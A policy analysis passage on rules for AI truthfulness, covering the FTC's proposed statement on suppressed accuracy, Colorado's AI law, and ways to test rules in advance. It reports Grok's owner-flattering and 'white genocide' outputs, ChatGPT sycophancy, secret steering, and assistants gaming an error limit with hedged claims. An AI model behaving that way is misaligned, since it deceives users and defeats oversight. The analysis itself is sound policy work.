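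There is little sign so far that vendors in general have changed their models' politics to please federal officials. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* compared seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted much with the political climate, and Grok's owner had his own reasons for wanting that. Brookings still warns that pressure to lean conservative to win favour with officials would undermine trust. The worry is reasonable but unproven, and the removal of most of the neutrality wording has made it somewhat less likely to come true. Repeating the comparison after a change of administration would be a much better test.

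The risk would be smaller if agencies measured the two principles on different tasks. They could check factual questions against known answers, regardless of which party the answers favor, and require equal treatment only where no side is right, as when two employees ask for help drafting opposing speeches. They could also add turnabout tests with proofs and CVs, and publish each set of questions after replacing it, so that outsiders could see whether an administration had been testing for truth or for agreement with its own views.

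## The US Federal Trade Commission's proposal on suppressed accuracy

A company can avoid the federal purchasing rule by not selling to the government, but consumer-protection law applies to anyone who sells to the American public. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, proposed using that law against companies that secretly steer AI systems away from accurate answers.

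The proposal originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to the models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) announced that it had voted 2–0 to ask for comments. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

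The official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August, a month after comments closed, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC uses the statement to describe what it may sue companies for, but if it sued, a court would decide whether it had read the law correctly. Companies may still change their products to avoid an investigation, which is expensive even for a company that wins.

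### How secret steering could count as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a test the FTC set out in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. According to the advocacy group Free Press (2026), the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived, and the company's motive doesn't matter.

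The FTC applies this test to AI by arguing that companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that current technology and available resources allow. It says users rely on this, since they accept answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. It concludes that a company probably deceives users if it steers its system towards aims they wouldn't expect and doesn't tell them. The FTC's examples include a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and a company that puts "equity" ahead of accuracy to avoid being sued.

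The FTC would generally not act against hallucinations, because they result from the limits of the technology. It also exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce speech that the US Constitution doesn't protect. It accepts that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. In a footnote, the FTC concedes that the line between bias and acceptable design "may be difficult to draw", but it counts a model that puts one ideological aim above everything else as biased.

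A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it has done. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, so a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. The further the design departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. The FTC doesn't prescribe any wording.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supports several of these points. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees that AI companies are not exempt from the law and that users deserve to know about unexpected aims. But he finds the FTC's evidence weak. When a claim is only implied and its meaning isn't clear from the advertisement, the FTC needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understand the claim the way the FTC does. Many of the slogans the FTC quotes, like "Meet your thinking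 partner", are what lawyers call puffery, vague praise that nobody takes literally.

The 90 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, traces it to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, in which 8.7 percent of users checked facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Users who don't check may trust the system, but they may also be busy or not care much about the answer. The figure doesn't show what they think the developer trained the system to do. According to Sayyed, the FTC's evidence that companies train models to distort facts is a single news report about an employee's remarks.

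Most people probably don't expect a general-purpose assistant to have a hidden political aim, and a survey could test this fairly cheaply. It would be harder to find out how they expect a model to balance accuracy against safety, tact and the law, because few people have thought about it.

### Colorado's law and the claim of pre-emption

The FTC's main example of outside pressure to steer AI output is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the agency says appears to "coerce companies" into changing output to advance the state's ideology. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, quotes the FTC as describing a law that requires AI companies to avoid output that might lead to "disparate impacts" (worse results for some groups than others), even when these come from a customer's foreseeable use of the output.

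Colorado had already repealed its original rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The current law, SB 26-189, dates from May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a place to live. In joint comments, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) explain that developers must document their systems and that companies using them must notify the people affected. If someone sues under existing discrimination law, the law also divides fault between the developer and the company that used the system.

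The law doesn't require companies to change a chatbot's answers. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes the FTC's proposal, believes the law would push them to retrain their models or add commentary to their output. That could happen because a developer who may have to pay for a customer's discrimination has a reason to adjust the system, just as the threat of defamation suits gave OpenAI a reason to block names.

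The FTC argues that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Sayyed replies that Section 5 prohibits a mismatch between what a company tells consumers and what its product does. If a company followed Colorado's law and disclosed that it had done so, then by the FTC's own reasoning it would deceive nobody. The company could therefore obey both laws, so they do not conflict.

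A federal appeals court has also rejected a similar use of a policy statement. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, a different agency, issued one on open access to the internet, and three years later it tried to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast. The court threw out the commission's order in 2010, holding that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Separately, Executive Order 14365 calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would be largely unnecessary if the FTC could override them alone.

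Some critics of the proposal share its concern about state laws. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues that companies generally can't build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state may set the rules for the whole country. R Street wants Congress to solve this with a national law.

### Hidden aims in tools that people trust

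Secret steering is a worry whatever the politics of the FTC's examples. A traveller who asks an assistant for the best hotel would want to know if its developer had told it to favour hotels that pay. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the proposal, agree that such hidden advertising can be deceptive. A hidden political aim could matter just as much to someone deciding how to vote.

The think tank FDD supports the FTC's general approach in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (FDD, 2026). It cites surveys showing that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that 60 percent read AI summaries in search results. Users click on a source cited in such a summary only 1 percent of the time. If a developer shaped these answers to serve a political aim, few readers would notice by checking the sources.

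Recent versions of Grok support the FTC's premise that a developer can change what a system tells the public without informing anyone. Public Knowledge and its partners recall that after one update, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. After another, it heaped unrealistic praise on Elon Musk. The three groups cite these episodes to argue that the government enforces its principles selectively, since they know of no FTC action against xAI over them.

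Szóka and colleagues think the market can deal with this, because users can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers. Comparison works when one assistant differs from the rest, but less well when the slant affects only a few subjects or when the assistants share it. They may share it if the Americans surveyed by Hall and his colleagues were right to see nearly all leading models as left-leaning.

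FDD would go further than the FTC and have companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. It found these outlets overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts, mainly because they publish a great deal and don't charge readers. The developers didn't intend this, so the rule would cover failing to mention where information came from as well as deliberate steering. It would be easier to enforce in one respect, since anyone can check whether an answer cites a Russian state broadcaster. But developers usually can't trace how much a particular source in the training data influenced an answer, and an official would have to decide which governments are hostile.

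### Whether anyone can measure suppressed accuracy

A developer can suppress a model's accuracy only if the model was accurate to begin with. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that no model starts out accurate. A model that has only learned to predict text reproduces the conflicting views in its training data. Any accuracy or neutrality it later has comes from further training, instructions and controls, all of which steer it.

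This refutes the idea that models are neutral until developers interfere, but an investigator doesn't need to assume that they are. Suppose a company adds a secret instruction to its model, and its own tests show that correct answers about crime statistics fall from 90 to 80 percent. The investigator can compare the model with and without the instruction, whatever the model was like before training. The company has knowingly made its product less accurate without telling its customers.

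The comparison needs questions with known answers, and many requests have no known answer. ZwillGen asked three leading assistants for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All of them chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein and the other two, Claude and Gemini, added Henry Ford. Nobody could prove that a hidden aim had made one of these lists worse. Sayyed would therefore limit the FTC's theory to what someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The limit is sensible, but it would exclude much of the political advice that prompted the proposal.

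Critics also dispute the assumption that correcting bias reduces accuracy. ZwillGen points to early face-recognition systems, which worked well for white men but less well for women and people with darker skin because of the photographs used to train them. Better training data improved the results for those groups.

This can raise overall accuracy. Suppose a system recognises 99 percent of the 900 users who resemble most of its training photographs and 80 percent of the other 100, or 971 of 1,000 in all. If retraining on a wider range of faces changes those rates to 98 and 96 percent, the system recognises 978.

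Some corrections for bias do reduce accuracy. Suppose a perfect system for judging loan applications assesses 100 people from each of two towns, and that 80 people from one and 60 from the other would repay. If the lender requires it to approve 70 from each town, the system has to reject 10 people who would repay and approve 10 who wouldn't, which makes 20 mistakes in 200 decisions instead of none. Whether a correction suppresses accuracy therefore depends on what it changes, and the FTC would have to test that separately for each system. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy.

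### Free speech and changes of government

In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News deceived viewers with its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC would have the same problem evaluating an AI company's promise of accuracy. They also cite a 2024 Supreme Court decision, Moody v. NetChoice, which held that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of opinion on social media.

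The courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, covers AI output in the same way. The amendment doesn't protect fraud, so the FTC can act when a company makes a false factual claim to sell its product. The FTC's legal position is much weaker if it first has to decide which answer about immigration is free of ideology.

The disclosure option has a similar weakness. American law lets the government require businesses to publish plain facts about what they sell, but courts are stricter when the required statement is controversial. A notice that a model has instructions not to recommend candidates is a plain fact, but a notice that the developer prefers ideology to accuracy is an accusation the developer may sincerely dispute. Sayyed suggests stating explicitly that a factual description of the system's aims and limits is enough, which would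 remove most of this problem.

Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science, vaccines or American history. Official bodies already disagree about vaccines. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines don't cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now says this conclusion is "not an evidence-based claim". If the FTC deferred to the CDC, a developer could come under suspicion for training a model to state the committee's conclusion plainly.

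The FTC has shown no sign of planning such a case, and a court might well reject it. But the agency seems less reluctant to judge editorial choices than it was in 2004. According to the Cato Institute, it warned Apple News in February 2026 that the app's selection of stories could deceive users. The proposal's examples of ideological aims all come from the political left, so developers may conclude that they have less to fear from steering toward the right.

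### How developers might respond

The table applies the FTC's reasoning to several things a developer might do. The last column is an interpretation, because no court has tested the theory.

| What the developer does | Effect on the answers | Likely position under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a common myth uncorrected | Some are false | Exempt, as a limit of the technology |
| Trains the model to correct the myth | Fewer are false | Lawful, but somebody may dispute the correction |
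| Trains the model to flatter users less | More are frank, fewer are pleasing | Probably lawful, if users want frank answers |
| Secretly adds a political aim | Some are slanted | Probably deceptive |
| Adds the same aim with a prominent notice | Just as slanted | Probably lawful |

The FTC assumes users usually want accuracy even if they don't ask for it, so correcting a plain myth should be safe. The same probably applies to training against flattery, as OpenAI did after finding a version of ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable". But ZwillGen notes that models drift towards flattery because users like it, and the FTC hasn't explained whether a developer who resists this is overriding users' wishes or serving them.

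Even where the law permits it, deliberately correcting a myth is riskier for a developer than doing nothing. The correction leaves a record of instructions, training data and emails that an investigator can request, while an uncorrected myth looks like an accident. Suppose correcting a set of medical myths would earn a developer $100,000 in goodwill, and an investigation would cost $10 million. The correction stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of an investigation by more than 1 percentage point. On most subjects the increase would be close to zero. It would be largest where officials believe the myth, which is also where the public most needs an independent source.

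The exemption for hallucinations has a loophole too. How often a model makes things up depends partly on whether its developer encourages it to guess. For example, the same model, GPT-5-mini, gave far more wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A company that wants its assistant to seem knowledgeable could encourage guessing and blame the false answers on technical limits. The FTC could close this loophole by limiting the exemption to errors that remain after reasonable efforts to prevent them.

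A developer worried about contested subjects could also make its model decline to discuss them. The proposal exempts only some refusals, but an open refusal is hard to call deceptive because the user can see it. A careful answer that one side considers slanted is easier to challenge. The rule could therefore lead developers to withhold answers on subjects such as abortion or immigration, although users who get too many refusals may switch to another assistant.

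The Cato Institute expects the proposal to slow model updates, because almost any change makes the answers worse in some users' view. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the administration blocked for security reasons. Anthropic re-released the model with a filter that sends some requests to weaker models, and Cato thinks this would be deceptive under the FTC's theory. The filter seems unlikely to count as deceptive if Anthropic tells users about it, and the cybersecurity exemption might cover part of it.

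Most companies could protect themselves most cheaply with a blanket notice, for example that the system "balances accuracy with safety, fairness and legal requirements". If every assistant displayed one, the notices wouldn't help anyone choose between assistants, and the experiments on warnings give little reason to think they would help users spot a slanted answer. A company with such a notice could also slant its answers more than before at less legal risk. The FTC could reject notices this vague, but it would then have to specify what a good one contains.

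Public Knowledge and its partners suggest requiring companies to publish their standing instructions to the model. These instructions already exist, so companies could comply without declaring an ideology. In a 2026 study, 89 percent of participants supported at least some openness of this kind. Published instructions could reveal an order to praise the company's owner, but not an aim that the developer had built in through training. A company that wanted to hide an aim could therefore train it into the model instead.

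In January, a company that sells hiring software in Denver will have to decide whether to follow Colorado's law. Following it and telling customers how this affects the software is probably the safest course. The company could ignore the law on the theory that federal law overrides it, but a Colorado court wouldn't have to accept the FTC's opinion. It could also leave Colorado or maintain a separate version for the state, either of which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) warns that the proposal discourages companies from obeying state law. If it does, job applicants could lose protection even though the FTC can't repeal the law.

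### Checking what companies claim about their products

The FTC already uses Section 5 more narrowly against AI companies, by checking whether they can support specific claims. In January 2025 it issued an order against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claims about what the product could do. In August 2025 it issued a similar order against Workado, which had misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

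The FTC can judge these cases without deciding what the best answer is. If a company advertises that its detector is right 95 percent of the time, the agency can ask for the test results. The company can comply by improving the detector or lowering the advertised number. ZwillGen considers this a workable standard for AI in general, and Public Knowledge and its partners also regard such cases as the proper use of the law.

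A case about a health book shows how the same approach can work when the product itself consists of statements. The publisher, Agora, sold a guide with a programme for treating type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court left it to medical experts to judge whether the programme worked, but found two advertising claims false. Agora had promised that the programme had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it dealt only with diet. It had also called the method "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, without any evidence that anyone had tested this.

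If the FTC applied this approach to chatbots, it could act against a company that promised political neutrality on a named test and failed it, or that falsely denied giving its model instructions about a politician. It couldn't act just because an answer was slanted. Some of the hidden steering that worries the FTC's supporters would therefore continue where companies had promised nothing specific.

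Checking claims also makes precise advertising riskier than vague advertising. A company needs tests to back up a claim of 95 percent accuracy on tax questions, but not to offer "an expert in your pocket." Cautious companies may drop the number, which leaves customers with less to compare. A duty to publish results on standard tests would prevent companies from withholding such numbers. Public Knowledge and its partners think this duty may eventually be lawful and useful, but that current tests are too unreliable to make compulsory, since many don't measure what they are supposed to.

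## How to estimate a rule's effects before adopting it

A legislature can estimate the effects of a rule on AI falsehoods before adopting it. The European Commission routinely publishes such estimates with its major proposals, and did so for the AI Act.

### The Commission's forecast for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared several options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated the cost with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the total hours that new tasks take by a typical wage. It assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop.

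| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of the duties on data, documentation and information | About €10,000 per system |
| Subtract what companies would do anyway | €6,000–7,000 per system |
| Express this as a share of development costs | Roughly 4–5% |
| Apply the share to all AI investment in the EU in 2025, at most €65 billion | About €3 billion |
| Count only high-risk systems, 5–15% of the total | €100–500 million |

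The officials' estimate leaves out a cost that matters for rules on falsehood. They put the work of making a system robust and accurate at €10,733, about as much as the other duties put together, but excluded it because a company has to make sure its product works anyway. That is a fair assumption about parcel-sorting software, since customers notice when a parcel goes to the wrong town. But a chatbot can sell well even if it invents people's birthdays, so its developer may do much less about accuracy than a law would demand.

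Other forecasters reached very different totals. Tech Monitor reported that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, expected the rules to reduce European AI investment by 20 percent, or €10.9 billion. The Commission replied that the think tank had treated too many systems as high-risk. The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. According to CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the Commission's cost figures, setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, but only companies without one pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains that Commission staff excluded this cost because they believed most AI companies already had such a system.

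Much of the dispute was therefore about how many companies had these procedures and how many systems would count as high-risk, both of which researchers could have checked. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked for a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, partly because he doubted the Commission's figure for high-risk systems.

Later studies found a higher share, but their figures are hard to compare with the Commission's. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study, applied the draft law to more than 100 real systems and classified 18 percent as high-risk and another 40 percent as unclear. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified 25.4 percent of 559 German start-ups as high-risk. However, it classified each company by its riskiest use of AI, and the companies had about four uses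 each. If each use independently had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, 25 percent of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴), so the finding is compatible with the Commission's range. The true share of uses is probably above 7 percent, though, because a company that works in medicine, for example, is likely to have several high-risk uses.

### Chatbots and the limits of the forecast

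The forecast's biggest gap concerned chatbots. The Commission proposed little for them beyond a duty to disclose that they were machines. Its glossary gave "automated conversation services in customer relations" as an example. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that this surprised EU legislators. The Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. The 2021 cost figures therefore don't cover the final law's duties for developers of general-purpose models.

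Better arithmetic wouldn't have closed this gap, because too few people were using language models for anyone to measure how often users checked the answers or what they did when a model refused. The danger itself was foreseeable, since Evans and colleagues warned in the same year that one system could tell personalised lies to millions of people.

The officials also quantified the law's costs but not its effect on what people would know. Their indicators for judging the law afterwards include serious incidents, investment and the public's trust in AI, and they count more trust as a better outcome. A rule that led people to trust chatbots more than they should would therefore look like a success. None of the indicators would show whether a rule had made systems withhold true answers.

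The officials foresaw that developers might shift investment to uses that the law doesn't cover, but not how much the law's burden would depend on whether the authorities did their own work on time. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow national preparations.

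### Tests on users and on models

In a randomised test, researchers give some people a version of the product that follows the rule and others the current product. The experiments on warning labels worked this way. Because chance decides who sees the label, any reliable difference between the groups must come from the label. Before requiring any labels, officials could have learned from a test with a few thousand participants that readers may trust unlabelled headlines more.

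These tests are weaker at measuring effects that take months or involve a whole society. For example, people get used to a notice over time, and a certificate means more once everyone has heard of it. The setting can also hide side effects. If participants have to stay on a survey page, the test can't show whether a refusal would have sent them to a search engine. A good test would let participants look elsewhere, then measure both what they believed at the end and what true things they had failed to learn.

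Officials can also test current models as if the rule were in force. Kalai and colleagues did this by telling models how many points they would lose for an error. Wang and colleagues retrained two models with a reward that penalized unsupported sentences. The first method takes days and shows how existing models react to the rule. Retraining takes longer but comes closer to what developers would do under a law. Neither method shows what a developer would choose, since it could also put a filter in front of the model, or leave the model unchanged and pay the fines.

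### Supervised trials with firms

Officials can observe some of those choices in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies develop or test products with guidance from the regulator. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs one for medical software. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes a pilot in which four companies took part and some of the work concerned making language models less prone to error. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* focuses on hallucinations, so this trial is the closest precedent for one on truthfulness. According to the *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the second phase was meant to show how current regulation performs in practice and where it could change.

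Spain opened an AI sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), no other EU country had one running in August of that year. According to the Spanish government's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), eleven systems completed the programme, and the organisers used the trial to improve their guides to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The guides may save other companies money. But the Act had been in force since August 2024, so the trial came too late to inform the decision to adopt the Act.

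A sandbox can show which requirements companies misunderstand and how many hours of work those requirements cause. It reveals much less about evasion, because the companies are volunteers and know that the regulator is watching. They may also join to attract investment. The Commission's assessment cites a study of a financial sandbox in which firms raised an average of 15 percent more capital over the two years after they entered. Officials who have spent a year helping a company may also find it harder to fine that company later.

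### Comparing places

If one jurisdiction already has a rule, others can look at what happened there. Examples are becoming more common, given the many state AI laws that Curl and Rozenshtein counted. Because places differ to begin with, researchers usually compare changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of searches for company names that produce an AI summary falls from 40 to 30 percent in Germany after a court ruling, and from 35 to 32 percent in Austria over the same period. The estimated effect of the ruling is the difference between the two drops, 7 percentage points, provided that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

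The method fails when a company changes its product everywhere. If Google reacted to the German ruling by removing summaries in both countries, the comparison would show no effect even though the ruling had a large one. It is also unreliable when the countries differ in too many ways. Pan and Xu found large gaps between Chinese and American models, but they couldn't separate the effect of one legal clause from that of decades of censorship.

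### Looking for loopholes and abuses

Another method is to have experts try to defeat the rule. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian did this for the AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). They looked for ways a company could save money by obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. By the figures they cite, compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while breaking the law can bring a fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, so the cheapest course may be to avoid the requirements legally.

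Yew and colleagues sort the loopholes by how much of the law a company escapes. It can keep its product outside the law, claim an exemption, or move the product into a less regulated category. For example, a company could have an employee approve everything its system recommends, then argue that the system has no autonomy and so isn't legally AI. If the employee approves everything without thinking, the people affected are no safer. Similar loopholes exist in other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, and seed producers avoided European rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals instead.

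A similar exercise for a limit of 30 falsehoods per 1,000 questions would soon turn up ways to meet the limit without being more truthful. An assistant could write that "several websites give 3 March as his birthday", which may be true even if the date is wrong. Or it could keep offering to answer easy follow-up questions, so that falsehoods make up a smaller share of its answers. The exercise doesn't show how many companies would do these things. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act.

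Experts can also role-play a hostile government by listing what officials with no interest in the rule's purpose could lawfully do with it. Public Knowledge and its partners did this informally when they warned that a future FTC could use the agency's proposed policy against answers about vaccines.

An official who decides which answers are correct could abuse an error limit, and one who only sets the confidence thresholds could do almost as much damage. If an official raised the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 for questions about police misconduct, a model that was 95 percent sure of its answer would have to decline, without the official ever calling a true statement false. A legislature could prevent this by writing the thresholds into the law. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely such abuse is, but a safeguard this easy to adopt may be worthwhile even if the chance is small.

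### A worked assessment

The earlier example with 1,000 questions shows how to combine such findings. An assistant that answers everything gives 250 false answers. With a strict threshold of 0.9, it gives 30 false answers and declines 400 questions. An official who counted only the assistant's errors would report an 88 percent reduction.

But the people who asked those 400 questions still want answers. Suppose they all turn to another source, such as a web forum or an assistant that the law doesn't cover, and that source answers a share *e* of the questions falsely. The total number of falsehoods is then 30 + 400*e*, which is more than 250 if *e* is above 220/400, or 55 percent. With a mild threshold of 0.5, the assistant gives 130 false answers and declines 150 questions, so the total is more than 250 only if *e* is above 120/150, or 80 percent.

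In both cases, the break-even point is the assistant's own error rate on the questions it declines. The mild threshold is safer because the assistant withholds only its worst answers, which most other sources can improve on.

Now suppose the other source is wrong 40 percent of the time.

| Threshold | False answers from the assistant | Questions asked elsewhere | False answers found elsewhere | All false answers | All right answers |
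|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Mild (0.5) | 130 | 150 | 60 | 190 | 810 |
| Strict (0.9) | 30 | 400 | 160 | 190 | 810 |

Users end up with 190 falsehoods under either threshold. Under the strict one, they have to take another 250 questions to another source, but they are no better informed because that source gets 40 percent of those questions wrong, the same share the assistant would have.

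The harm also depends on how many falsehoods people believe. If users caught half of all falsehoods before the rule, they believed 125 of the 250. If the rule makes them less watchful and they catch only 30 percent, they believe 133 of the 190, which is 8 more than before, even though they see 60 fewer. The rule increases the number of believed falsehoods whenever the share that users catch drops below about 34 percent.

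Even then, the rule may do more good than harm, because people get 810 right answers instead of 750. If they believe all the right answers, the rule leads them to believe 8 more falsehoods and 60 more truths. It backfires only if believing a falsehood does more than 7.5 times as much harm as believing a right answer does good.

The result also changes if people never ask half of the declined questions again. The strict threshold then leaves only 110 falsehoods but also only 690 right answers, 60 fewer than without the rule.

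### What officials could measure in advance

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| False answers and refusals under the rule | Run current models on questions from real users | Developers will change the models |
| What people do after a refusal | Randomised trial in which they can use any source | Habits may change over the years |
| Error rate of the other source | Check the answers people find to the declined questions | Some questions have no agreed answer |
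| Share of falsehoods that people catch | Randomised trial lasting several weeks | Publicity about the rule may change trust |
| Harm of a falsehood compared with the good of a right answer | Partly from studies of injuries and losses | Requires a value judgement |

Officials have to measure the other source's error rate on the declined questions, which are harder than average. If they used its error rate on all questions, say 10 percent, they would expect the strict threshold to leave 70 falsehoods instead of 190.

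The trial would also have to be large. In the example, the share of questions that leave someone believing a falsehood rises from 12.5 to 13.3 percent. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 28,000 questions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. At 100 questions per person, each group would need 280 people, and more in practice because one person's results tend to be alike. If a small trial found no significant difference, that would be only weak evidence that there is none.

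How developers respond to the rule may matter more than anything else, and it is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose the rule led the developer to raise the assistant's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent on the 250 questions of medium difficulty. Under the strict threshold, the assistant would then decline only 150 questions, and total falsehoods would fall from 190 to about 103. A sandbox could give some indication of whether companies would make such improvements, but they might behave differently once they had to pay for the work themselves and compete with others.

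### The case for starting early

Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that people should begin work on truthfulness standards immediately, because there was little precedent to constrain the discussion, few powerful companies had a stake in the outcome, and the first rules might influence all later ones.

Part of this argument is out of date. Companies including Baidu and Microsoft have since commented on draft rules for AI output, so chatbots now have entrenched interests behind them. Early rules also don't always last. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI law before the original requirements took effect. The argument may still hold for newer uses, such as assistants that negotiate with each other on behalf of their owners.

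A stronger reason to start studying rules early is that some regulation is likely anyway. With so many legislatures at work, they will often pass a rule nobody has studied if no studied one is available. The Commission similarly argued in its assessment that without an EU law, member states would probably pass their own, which could cost companies as much or more. Studying a rule also doesn't commit anyone to adopting it. If a trial shows that users ignore a truthfulness certificate, the government can drop the idea and lose only what it spent on the trial.

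### The Collingridge dilemma

Early regulation faces a problem named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The Commission's forecast illustrates how hard it is to foresee effects early. If the EU had waited until 2026, officials would have known far more about chatbots, but businesses and schools would already have built their routines around them.

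Nobody knows at first what a rule will do, and companies that have paid to comply with it may later oppose repealing it because newcomers would be spared the expense.

Evans and colleagues also recognise that drawing attention to AI falsehoods could bring harmful or excessive rules sooner. They answer that some rules will emerge anyway, and that careful thought makes good ones more likely. Whether this justifies the work depends on how much it improves the rules and how much it speeds them up.

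Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without early work a rule would arrive in ten years and have a 40 percent chance of being bad. If nobody repeals it, the expected time under a bad rule over the next 30 years is 0.4 × 20, or 8 years. If early work brings the rule forward by three years, that expected time falls only if the chance of a bad rule drops below 8/23, or about 35 percent. This calculation ignores the benefit of getting a good rule sooner. Careful experiments could plausibly lower the chance that much, but a campaign that excited politicians without producing evidence might not.

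### Expiry dates and planned reviews

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. An expiry date helps with this because the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. In the calculation above, if every bad rule lapsed after five years, adopting one earlier would do no extra harm, because it would last five years whenever it began. But lawmakers may renew a rule without examining it, and a government that uses a rule for censorship has a strong incentive to renew it. Expiry dates can also discourage investment. A developer is unlikely to spend two years making a model more accurate to comply with a rule that has eighteen months left. Expiry dates therefore suit duties that require little investment, such as displaying a notice, better than those that require new technology.

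A planned review leaves the rule in force but requires someone to look at the evidence. In 2021, the Commission planned to report on the AI Act five years after it began to apply, which is a long time for a technology that spreads as fast as ChatGPT did. The final law requires more frequent reviews of some parts, including the list of banned practices. In 2026, the Parliament and Council expanded that list to include AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

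Reviewers also need measurements from before the rule. Once every assistant follows the strict threshold, it is hard to measure how often people used to catch an assistant's mistakes. A legislature could therefore order these measurements before the rule takes effect and specify in the law which results would trigger a change to the rule. For the strict threshold in the example, one trigger could be evidence that people who look elsewhere get false answers to more than 55 percent of the declined questions.
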